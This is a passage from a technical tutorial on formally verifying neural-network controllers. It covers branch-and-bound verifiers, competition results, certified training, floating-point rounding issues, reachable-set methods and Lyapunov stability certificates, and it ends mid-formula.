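When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, α,β-CROWN cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately, a method called *branch and bound*. In the running example, one cut at zero is enough. On [0, 1], the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. On [−1, 0], the first is off and the second on, and the result is again 0.5x. Neither half needs an approximation, so the slope no longer matters and the range is exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

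Splitting helps plain intervals too, but far more slowly. Proving that x⁺ stays within [−0.6, 0.6] takes 14 equal pieces with plain intervals and two with linear bounds. If a plant with six state variables needed the same refinement along every axis, plain intervals would need about 7.5 million pieces and linear bounds would need 64.

The program discards every piece on which the bound proves the property and cuts the rest again. It can cut along the longest side, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to cut along the input whose range times its coefficient in the linear bound is largest, since that input affects the bound most. A GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once.

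Cutting the input box suits controllers, which often have only a few inputs. It is infeasible for a small colour image with 3,072 input values, because cutting each range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. For such networks, verifiers split on neurons instead, with one branch assuming that a chosen neuron is on and the other that it is off. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to an efficient way to include these assumptions in the bounds. Once every neuron in a branch is fixed, the remaining problem is linear, so in exact arithmetic the search would always finish, though it may have to go through an exponential number of branches.

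A run has three possible outcomes:

- *Verified*: the bounds prove the property on every piece.
- *Falsified*: the program has found an input that violates the property. It looks for one before computing any bounds, by following the gradient toward a violation from many starting points.
- *Unknown*: the time limit has passed without a proof or a violation.

In the running example, x = 1 gives x⁺ = 0.5, which violates the limit 0.4. The limit 0.6 holds, but a single pass with α = ½ is inconclusive, and one cut is enough to prove it.

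### How large a network tools can verify

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the judges marked none of its results incorrect.

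Another entry shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with optimized slopes, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is rough because the winner used a GPU and SuperSimple did not.

Small networks have become much easier to verify. The original attempts to verify the 186 ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds.

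The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, but the network's size can be a misleading guide to how hard those proofs were. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. When only a few inputs can vary, most activations in a large network hardly change, and the verifier has little to approximate.

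Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Two vision transformers in the same competition have at most 76,000 parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Transformers multiply intermediate values and use several kinds of nonlinear function, and each of these operations adds approximation error. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but Kaulen and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier. Its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that reported every property as safe would rarely be caught.

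The problems closest to control use small networks but cover much larger input boxes. A safety proof for a policy has to cover a whole region of states, while an image property typically covers only tiny changes to one test picture. One benchmark tests whether a quadrotor's learned controller, combined with a network that models its motion, meets a stability condition called the decrease condition of a Lyapunov function. The network has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, and no other tool solved more than nine.

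These results concern networks on their own. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers a companion competition for complete control loops, describes reasoning about a network inside such a loop as a separate challenge, because the bounds must hold as the network acts repeatedly. It also notes that current methods still cannot handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

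### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how hard they are to verify. On [−1, 1], the running example's policy is also equal to

u = −0.7·(ReLU(x + 1) − 1).

This network has one neuron, whose input lies in [0, 2], so it is always on. Linear bounds therefore give the exact range of x⁺ in a single pass, without splitting the neuron into cases or choosing a good slope. A benchmark generator called ReluSplitter makes properties harder to prove by rewriting a network so that neurons that were always on or always off can switch, while the function stays the same.

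*Certified training* computes bounds on the network's output over a box of inputs around each training example, and penalizes the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. The bounds are differentiable, so gradient descent can tighten them. The finished network is easier to verify because it was trained to improve the same bounds that the verifier checks.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained this way. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proves that no change within the allowed size alters the answer. The four classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, gave these results with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

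| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Normal width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Normal width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for this guarantee reduces accuracy. The networks trained for changes of up to 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of unmodified images. The guarantee also covers only a small neighbourhood of each image, since a change of 8/255 is barely visible.

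Certified training also doesn't remove the computational limit. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the difference may only reflect the wide network's timeouts. If every timeout were a safe case, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%. The verifier cannot determine which network is more robust, even with more than 16 minutes per image.

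Trading some performance for provability may be more worthwhile for controllers. A designer can often choose a small network and has only a few inputs to cover, and a provable policy may still be useful even if it performs slightly worse. The image results are not enough to confirm this, because a controller has to satisfy a different kind of property over a much larger region.

### From the proof to the deployed program

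The soundness theorem covers the algorithm but not the verifier's code, which must also be correct. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, Agate, had 955 such results, most of which seem to come from a last-minute bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one such result, on a benchmark designed with counterexamples where the usual searches miss them. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, so the organizers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

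Correct code can still prove the wrong statement, because most verification theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, while computers round the result of nearly every operation. Consider a third version of the running policy:

u = −0.7·(ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸).

Over the real numbers, the neuron is always on for x in [−1, 1], the policy equals −0.7x, and linear bounds prove that x⁺ stays in [−0.5, 0.5]. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so x + 10⁸ rounds to 10⁸ and the action is zero for every state in the box. The plant is then unstable, even though the proof is correct over the real numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same network computes −0.7x almost exactly.

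Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but an attacker could build one. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to exploit rounding errors to find inputs that violate a property a verifier had supposedly proved. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic in the deployed program and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

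Rounding also affects untampered networks when a property holds or fails by a tiny amount. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the 2025 competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance raised the number of incorrect results from 7 to 58, excluding those from SobolBox, a sampling-based tool that is unsound by design. The higher count is not necessarily more accurate, because, as Ladner and colleagues point out, a tolerance changes the property being checked, and a tool can be right about the original property but wrong about the relaxed one.

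One remedy is *outward rounding*, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that its own rounding never makes a bound too tight. To cover the deployed program as well, the bounds must allow for the precision and order of operations that the program uses. For the policy with 10⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, the neuron's output then lies between 10⁸ − 8 and 10⁸ + 8, the action between −5.6 and 5.6, and x⁺ between −6.8 and 6.8. This range is sound but too wide to be useful, though its width at least shows the engineer that something is wrong. The bounds widen much less for networks with weights of ordinary size. Floating-point soundness can also slow verification. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers it on ordinary processors but relies on GPUs to handle large networks.

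An engineer can instead prove the property with a margin for rounding error. If rounding can change the output by at most η, a proof that x⁺ stays below 0.6 − η guarantees that it stays below 0.6 in the deployed program. This stricter property may take more splitting to prove, or may be false. The engineer also has to find an η that holds for every order in which the hardware might add the numbers.

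Fixing the software and hardware makes that calculation easier. The 2026 competition checked every counterexample with one version of one program on a specified processor, which makes the verdicts reproducible. But Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases could still get different verdicts on other setups. A proof about a deployed policy that relies on a fixed setup has to be repeated whenever an update changes the arithmetic, even if the weights stay the same.

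## Reachable sets of a closed loop with a neural controller

A bound on a network's output covers one action. In a closed loop, the network acts repeatedly, and its earlier actions affect the states it acts on later. Any slack in the first bound therefore enlarges the set of states that the second bound must cover.

The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at that time, for any start in a given initial set and any allowed disturbances. The *reachable tube* up to time T is the union of these sets from time 0 to T. If the tube contains no unsafe state, the system is safe until T. For many types of system, no algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021, *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*). Tools instead compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is certain to contain the true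 one. This proves safety if the larger set contains no unsafe state, but the true set may be safe even when the larger one does contain unsafe states.

### Why linear loops are easy

With a linear plant, a linear policy and convex sets of starts and disturbances, the reachable set at each moment is convex. A convenient shape for tracking it is the *zonotope*, which has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, g_p called generators. It consists of all points

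c + a₁g₁ + … + a_p g_p, with every aᵢ between −1 and 1.

An interval is a zonotope with one generator, and a square is one with two. A program can apply a linear map exactly by multiplying the centre and every generator by the map's matrix. It can also add a disturbance exactly by appending the disturbance's generators to the list.

Boxes are simpler but lose precision. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step. A square of starting states becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. If the program rotates the previous box at every step and puts a new upright box around it, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set has returned to the original square. Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*. A zonotope avoids it here because its two generators rotate with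 the state.

Zonotopes have a cost of their own, since the list of generators grows at every step. Replacing a long list with a shorter one that encloses the same set brings the wrapping effect back. For linear systems there is a way around this. The effects of the start and of each disturbance add up without interacting, so the program can follow them separately. If A is the closed-loop matrix and W the set of disturbances, the state after k steps lies in

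AᵏX₀ + W + AW + … + Aᵏ⁻¹W,

where X₀ is the initial set and the plus signs add sets point by point. Each step requires one new term, which the program gets by multiplying the previous one by A. It never feeds an enlarged set back into the dynamics, so errors do not build up.

In continuous time, the program must also cover the states between steps, but the excess this adds to the reachable set shrinks in proportion to the step size. Althoff and colleagues report that these methods typically need further reduction techniques only beyond about 1,000 state variables. The methods are also fast enough to run on real machines. One modular robot recomputes its reachable sets while it works beside people, and automatically reprograms its safety check whenever someone rebuilds the robot in a new shape.

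### What the network adds

A ReLU network can split a convex set into as many convex pieces as its neurons have on/off patterns, and each piece can split again at the next step. Early tools for closed loops tracked these pieces exactly, but the pieces soon became so numerous that the tools had to merge them into convex hulls or boxes, which often added large regions the system could never reach.

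Most current tools enclose the network's output with bounds like those in the previous section. The simplest version, which Li and colleagues describe, computes a box around the next state and uses it as the input for the following step. Every box is sound for any network, so the final tube is too, but it may be too large to prove anything, depending on how the overestimate grows.

In the running example, starting from |x| ≤ 1 with no disturbance, plain intervals multiply the radius of the set by 1.9 at every step and linear bounds with slope α = ½ multiply it by 0.85. The true factor is 0.5. The disturbance adds 0.1 to the radius at each step.

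| Step | Plain intervals | Linear bounds, α = ½ | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 27 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 681 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 418,000 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The interval bound diverges, although the system is stable. The linear bound settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.85), or about 0.67, while the true radius settles at 0.2. An engineer could use the linear bound to prove that the state stays within 1, but not that it eventually stays within 0.3.

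The linear bound would also diverge if the plant were slightly less stable. With a plant coefficient of 1.4 instead of 1.2, the true radius without disturbance shrinks by 30% per step, but the bound with α = ½ grows by 5% per step. The relaxation still gives a usable one-step bound, but over a long horizon the tube becomes too loose to be useful.

### Taylor models

Better methods keep a formula for how the current state depends on the starting state, instead of reducing the set of possible states to a box at every step. One such formula is a *Taylor model*, which consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error.

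For the plant ẋ = −x, with x₀ in [−1, 1] and times up to 0.1, the polynomial x₀(1 − t + t²/2) closely approximates the solution, and the program has to find a remainder that is guaranteed to bound the error. It tries a remainder, say ±0.001, and inserts the polynomial plus this remainder into the integral form of the equation, x(t) = x₀ − ∫x ds. The result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.1³/6 from integrating the polynomial and 0.1 · 0.001 from integrating the remainder, or about 0.00027 in total. This is smaller than 0.001, which proves that the true solution stays within 0.001 of the polynomial. If the difference had been larger than 0.001, the program would have tried a wider remainder.

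With a neural controller, the program can insert the network's linear bounds into the polynomial. The plant's 1.2x and the policy's −0.7x then partly cancel, because both are formulas in the same starting state. But the remainder is still a box that carries over from each step to the next, so it is subject to the wrapping effect.

### Polynomial zonotopes

A *polynomial zonotope* is like a zonotope, except that the weights on its generators can include powers and products such as a₁² or a₁a₂. For example, the points (a, a²) with a between −1 and 1 trace part of a parabola, which no ordinary zonotope can represent exactly. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) explains that this helps because nonlinear systems generally have nonconvex reachable sets, and enclosing them tightly requires either a nonconvex shape or many convex pieces.

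Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, use these sets to track the reachable states of a plant with a neural controller. They replace each neuron with a quadratic function plus an error term. For a ReLU neuron with input z in [−1, 1], one such function is 0.25(z + 1)². It lies 0 to 0.25 above the ReLU curve, so the error band is half as high as the one between the two lines with α = ½.

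In the running example, the squares from the two neurons cancel, leaving −0.7x plus an error of at most 0.175 times the current radius. Without disturbance, the radius is therefore multiplied by 0.675 at each step instead of 0.85. With disturbance, it settles at about 0.31, which is about 50% larger than the true radius of 0.2 but less than half the radius given by the linear bounds.

For the whole loop, the program first computes the set of actions the network can produce from the current set of states. It joins the two sets so that they share the same weights, which preserves the link between each state and its action. It then holds the action constant until the next control update, computes the states the plant can reach over that period, drops the action from the result and repeats. It represents the accumulated errors as a zonotope instead of a box, which slows their growth.

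The extra precision requires more computation. Squaring a set with 100 generators of this kind can add 5,050 new ones, so the program has to simplify the set repeatedly or use linear approximations in some layers. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes the same trade-off between linear and polynomial formulas.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method's running times with published results for other tools. On a cruise-control task with a tanh network, a smooth alternative to ReLU, their method took 2 seconds. Of two tools based on Taylor models, POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,512. But on another small task, their method failed and POLAR succeeded in 3 seconds.

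### Splitting the starting set

Tools can also split the starting set and follow each piece separately, much as verifiers do for a single network. In the running example without disturbance, splitting the set once at zero keeps the computed reachable sets exact at every step, because neither half ever crosses zero.

With disturbance, the half [0, 1] becomes [−0.1, 0.6] after one step and must be cut at zero again. Cutting every piece this way at every step would produce more than a million pieces after 20 steps. In one dimension, the program can merge the pieces into one interval without loss, but in higher dimensions the merged shape usually includes states that the system cannot reach.

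### What the tools can prove

The ARCH-COMP competition tests verification tools on complete control loops. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the plant, and JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes for the network. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can analyse without the plant.

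| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | Not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | Undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
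| Airplane | 12 | Unsafe, 6.8 s | Unsafe, 6.1 s | Unsafe, 1.9 s |

Results on the quadrotor task depend heavily on the method. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring the aircraft's altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. The three position and three velocity coordinates each start within 0.4 of zero. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, about 100 times as long as CORA. JuliaReach succeeded only after the 0.4 bound was reduced to 0.004, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. But no tool is best on every task, since CORA could not decide the double pendulum task, which the other two solved by splitting.

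Training made a similar difference in the navigation task, where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. Engineers trained two networks of the same size, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states, so that small changes in the state would have less effect on its actions. CORA verified the second network about 180 times as fast as the first, and CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for it instead of 640. The previous section left open whether training for verifiability helps controllers as well as image classifiers, and in this task it clearly does. But this is only one task, and the comparison does not measure whether the second network controls the robot less efficiently.

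The docking task remains unsolved. For 40 seconds, a spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. The plant is linear, so its reachable sets would be easy to compute if the policy were linear too. But the policy is a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the reachable set CORA computes "explodes over time", even though simulated runs look stable.

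Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set also leaves very little margin. At its worst corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a 2% over-approximation is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities.

Frequent control updates also make verification harder, because each action adds some over-approximation. In the CartPole task, a network balances a pole on a cart and chooses a new action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA produced a proof, and only with the starting range of each state variable reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original starting set's volume.

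The tools can also prove that a controller is unsafe. CORA simulates random runs, and if one violates the requirement, it computes a reachable set around that run to rule out numerical error. Three tools showed in this way that the airplane controller violates its limits. JuliaReach found a violation within seven control updates, or 0.7 seconds, from the initial state with every coordinate at its highest value. Such proofs are quick because one violating run is enough, whereas a safety proof has to cover every initial state.

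Some of the positive results cover less than the original requirement. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the pilot may respond to each instruction with any of several accelerations. The tools checked only two fixed rules, one that picks the middle value and one that picks the value that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

On the pendulum task, the result also depends on the timing model. The other three tools proved that a neural controller meets its requirement when it updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The same controller violates the requirement when it updates continuously, as immrax assumes.

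Recent progress on these benchmarks has been more in speed than in solving new problems. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems, though JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

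The methods described so far start with a finished policy. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* does not need one and computes the states that at least one policy could keep safe under the worst disturbance.

In the plant of the running example, suppose the action is limited to |u| ≤ 0.2 and the state must stay within [−1, 1]. The safety margin of a state is 1 − |x|. Let V_k(x) be the smallest margin over the next k steps if the policy always makes the best choice and the disturbance the worst. Then V₀(x) = 1 − |x|, and

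V_{k+1}(x) = min(1 − |x|, max_u min_w V_k(1.2x + u + w)).

A policy can keep the state safe for k steps exactly when V_k(x) is not negative. Near the limits, the best action pushes the state inward by 0.2 and the worst disturbance pushes it outward by 0.1. For one step, the safe states are therefore those with 1.2|x| − 0.1 ≤ 1, or |x| ≤ 0.917. The engineer can also get a policy from V_k by applying whichever action achieves the maximum.

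In continuous time, this recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Neither version requires convexity, so the plant can be nonlinear and the safe set can have any shape. The main limit is memory, because the usual solvers store the value at every point of a grid. With 100 points per axis, five state variables require 10 billion values, or 40 gigabytes at four bytes each. Six require 4 terabytes, which is roughly where grid methods stop being practical. The twelve in the quadrotor task would require 10²⁴ values.

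Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin's DeepReach, published in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of the value. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output and its derivatives are from satisfying the differential equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error, so it doesn't require known solutions. It starts at the end of the horizon, where the value is the safety margin, and gradually works backward. The network uses sine functions instead of ReLUs because the equation depends on the value's gradients, which sine networks represent well. Bansal and Tomlin applied the method to problems with nine and ten state variables.

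DeepReach does not need a grid, but it loses the worst-case guarantee. A small average error at the training points does not limit the error elsewhere, and even a small error can mislabel an unsafe state as safe by turning a negative value positive.

### Sampling a learned tube

Simulation can restore part of the guarantee. In 2023, Albert Lin and Somil Bansal proposed running the learned policy from random starting states and recording the highest learned value among the states from which it fails. They count only states with values above this threshold as safe. The threshold is a single number, so the convex scenario theorem applies with d = 1. About 13,800 simulations are enough for ε = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁶.

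The resulting statement limits how often a random start is unsafe but labelled safe. It does not rule out such states, and because the limit is a fraction of all starts, unsafe states can still make up a large part of the region labelled safe if that region is small. If only 1% of starts are labelled safe, a limit of 0.1% on all starts allows a tenth of those labelled safe to be unsafe.

Smith and colleagues use sampling both before and during the race in their drone-racing system, which has 12 state variables for the two drones together. Before the race, they certify a coarse region by subtracting the sampled drift bound described earlier from the safety margins. During the race, if the drone is outside that region, the system draws a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary and runs simulations from 158 random starting states inside it. If some fail, the system shrinks the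 ball to exclude them and draws new samples. Once every sample in a batch passes, the learned policy can take control anywhere in the ball. Outside these regions, a planner tries to steer the drone back to a certified region, without any guarantee.

Smith and colleagues leave a proof for the full cycle of shrinking and retesting to future work, but a simple argument provides one. A ball in which more than 10% of the starts fail passes a fresh batch with probability below 0.9¹⁵⁸, or about 6 in 100 million, so the total probability of error over a thousand rounds is below one in ten thousand.

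The larger problem is that, for the coarse region, the 10% again limits only the share of all sampled starts that are both unsafe and certified. A region that covers less than a tenth of the sampled starts would satisfy this bound even if every state in it were unsafe.

Smith and colleagues note that both certificates also describe random states, not the states the drone reaches in flight. A racing policy may spend much of its time near the edge of the safe region, where errors are most likely. In 500 simulated starts, Smith and colleagues' system overtook safely more often than the alternatives they tested, but its decisions took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between control updates.

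### Finite and unbounded horizons

A reachable tube computed up to time T gives no guarantee after T. The longest horizon in the competition is 40 seconds, and the shortest is 0.4. Exact computation does not remove this limitation. In the example with |u| ≤ 0.2, a policy can keep the plant safe for five steps only if it starts with |x| ≤ 0.70. For 20 steps, the bound falls to 0.513, and for an unlimited time it is 0.5. A policy can keep a plant that starts at 0.6 within [−1, 1] for eight steps, but under the worst disturbances no policy can keep it there for a ninth. A correct eight-step proof would therefore cover a state from which failure may already be unavoidable.

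Extending the tube step by step covers only a finite horizon unless the sets begin to repeat. If the reachable set after some number of steps lies inside the starting set, the tube computed so far covers all future time, because the same argument applies again from there. Althoff and colleagues warn that this computation often never ends, even when the sets are converging.

Loose bounds can still prove that the state never leaves an interval. For the running example's network, linear bounds with α = ½ take [−1, 1] to [−0.95, 0.95] in one step, disturbance included, so a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there forever. The same bounds take [−0.2, 0.2] to [−0.27, 0.27], so they cannot prove that the state stays within this smaller interval, although it does. The smallest interval they can certify has a radius of about 0.67, more than three times that of the smallest interval the state actually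 stays within.

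## Lyapunov certificates of stability

Unlike a reachable tube, a Lyapunov certificate is not limited to a finite time horizon. The engineer checks a condition on a single step of the closed loop at every state in a region, and the proof covers all later steps. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892. Neither his theorem nor its converse requires convexity.

### The theorem and its converse

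Suppose the closed loop has an equilibrium at x = 0, so a state that reaches 0 stays there. Let S be a closed, bounded region around 0 that no trajectory leaves. A *Lyapunov function* V is continuous, zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else in S, and it shrinks at every step:

V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ)V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1−κ)ᵗ times its starting value. It therefore tends to zero, and the state has to approach 0, the only point where V is zero. This makes S part of the *region of attraction*, the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare V to the energy of a system that keeps losing energy until it comes to rest.

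This argument depends on the policy only through the next state x⁺, so V(x) = x² certifies both the linear policy and the two-neuron network in the running example without disturbance.

An actuator limit shows why the region matters. Suppose the policy clips its action to |u| ≤ 0.2, which a ReLU network can do exactly. Without disturbance, a plant at x = 1 stays there because 1.2 − 0.2 = 1, and a plant beyond 1 moves further away. The region of attraction is the interval between −1 and 1. Requiring faster convergence shrinks the certified region. With V(x) = x², the condition holds up to |x| of about 0.98 for κ = 0.01, but only up to about 0.80 for κ = 0.1.

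With disturbances, the state may never settle at 0, so the certificate has to allow V to rise a little. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, use the condition V(x⁺) ≤ (1−κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ depends only on the disturbance. For the linear policy without clipping,

(0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w².

Since 2w² is at most 0.02, the next state satisfies (x⁺)² ≤ 0.04 whenever x² ≤ 0.04. This recovers the exact interval [−0.2, 0.2].

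The converse theorems state that if the closed loop converges, a Lyapunov function exists. One such function is the sum of x² along the whole future trajectory. In the running example, this sum is x² + x²/4 + x²/16 + … = 4x²/3, and each step removes its first term. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a similar sum, V, and rescales it to W = 1 − e^(−V), which is 1 where V is infinite. With the clipped policy, W is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction, |x| < 1. The rescaling goes back to the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov.

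Every neural policy that stabilizes its plant therefore has a certificate. But the converse theorem defines V through infinitely long trajectories and doesn't provide a practical formula for it, so the engineer still has to find a usable V and check it.

### How convexity makes the search tractable

For a linear closed loop x⁺ = Ax, the convex search for a quadratic certificate xᵀPx requires P to be positive definite and AᵀPA − P to be negative definite. Consider the plant

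x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂,  x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂.

The obvious candidate x₁² + x₂² fails because it rises from 1 to 4.25 when the state moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5). Giving x₂² any weight above 7.11, such as 8, works. These acceptable weights form an interval, and in general the acceptable matrices P form a convex set.

For linear systems, this search is also complete. Every stable linear loop has a quadratic certificate, so if none exists, the loop is unstable.

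For plants whose equations are polynomials, engineers use *sums of squares* to check the conditions on a Lyapunov function V. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. To test whether a polynomial has this form, they write it as zᵀQz, where z lists monomials such as x₁ and x₁x₂, and search for a positive semidefinite matrix Q, which is a convex problem. The same search can also find the coefficients of V, because the conditions on V and on its decrease are both linear in them.

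In the continuous-time system ẋ₁ = −x₂ − x₁³, ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂³, for example, the linear part only rotates the state, so testing that part cannot determine whether the system is stable. With V = x₁² + x₂², the rotation terms cancel and the rate of change of V is −2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴, which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

Dawson and colleagues note that the method covers only polynomial systems and scales poorly with dimension. A polynomial of degree six in 12 variables needs a matrix Q with 103,740 independent entries. If the policy is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of V and the search is no longer convex. The change of variables that removes such products for linear systems has no equally general counterpart for polynomial systems.

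### Hard cases without a network

Deciding whether a system is stable is hard even without a neural network in the loop. Amir Ali Ahmadi proved in 2012 that it is strongly NP-hard even when every term in the equations is cubic. He takes a polynomial p whose terms all have degree four and has the state move downhill on it, ẋ = −∇p(x). If p is positive everywhere except at the origin, p is itself a Lyapunov function and the state converges to the origin. If p is zero or negative at some other point, a trajectory from that point either stays put or moves to lower values, so it can't converge to the origin, where p is zero. Deciding stability is therefore as hard as deciding whether p is positive away from the origin, a problem that can encode logic problems such as the 3-SAT formulas described earlier.

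Restricting the search to polynomials can also rule out every valid certificate. Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo gave an example in 2011:

ẋ = −x + xy,  ẏ = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but some first move far away from it. A trajectory that starts at (k, k), with k > 1, later passes through (e^(k−1), 1). For k = 11, it goes from (11, 11) to about (22,026, 1). A certificate for the whole plane has to decrease along this path and also grow without limit far from the origin. No polynomial can do both, because its value at (k, k) grows only like a power of k, while its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially. The non-polynomial function ln(1 + x²) + y² meets both conditions.

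The example rules out polynomial certificates only for the whole plane. Matthew Peet showed in 2009 that sufficiently smooth systems that converge exponentially have polynomial certificates on bounded regions, although the degree may be high.

Candidates for V can also be neural networks. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) illustrates the search for one on the same system. The first candidate, a ReLU network with eight neurons, divides the square [−10, 10]² into 16 pieces and violates the conditions on ten of them. These violations then guide further training. *Hyperlyve* also proves that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so a violating state is easy to confirm, but proving that none exists may take exponential time.

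### Training the policy and certificate together

Most neural methods train the policy and the Lyapunov function V together, using the decrease condition as a loss. The loss covers only sampled states, but the theorem requires the condition to hold at every state in the region. The usual remedy is *counterexample-guided synthesis*, which searches for states where the condition fails, adds them to the training data, retrains both networks, and repeats until it finds no more. A verifier then tries to prove that none remain.

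In the running example, suppose the policy starts as u = −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.1·ReLU(−x). This policy decreases V(x) = x² for positive states, but it moves x = −1 to −1.1, which raises V from 1 to 1.21. If the training data include x = −1, gradient descent increases the 0.1 weight. Once that weight exceeds 0.2, V decreases for negative states too.

In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained neural certificates on counterexamples found by an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula about real numbers has a solution. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that this approach could handle only simple controllers and ran into errors beyond two state variables. Its own method searches for counterexamples by gradient ascent, which takes much less computation, and runs a full verifier only after training.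 Missing a counterexample then wastes time but does not affect soundness, because the verifier still has to prove the condition.

Yang and colleagues also build part of the theorem into the networks. They subtract the policy network's output at the equilibrium from its output at the current state, so the equilibrium is always in the right place. For V, they use either a quadratic function or

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁,

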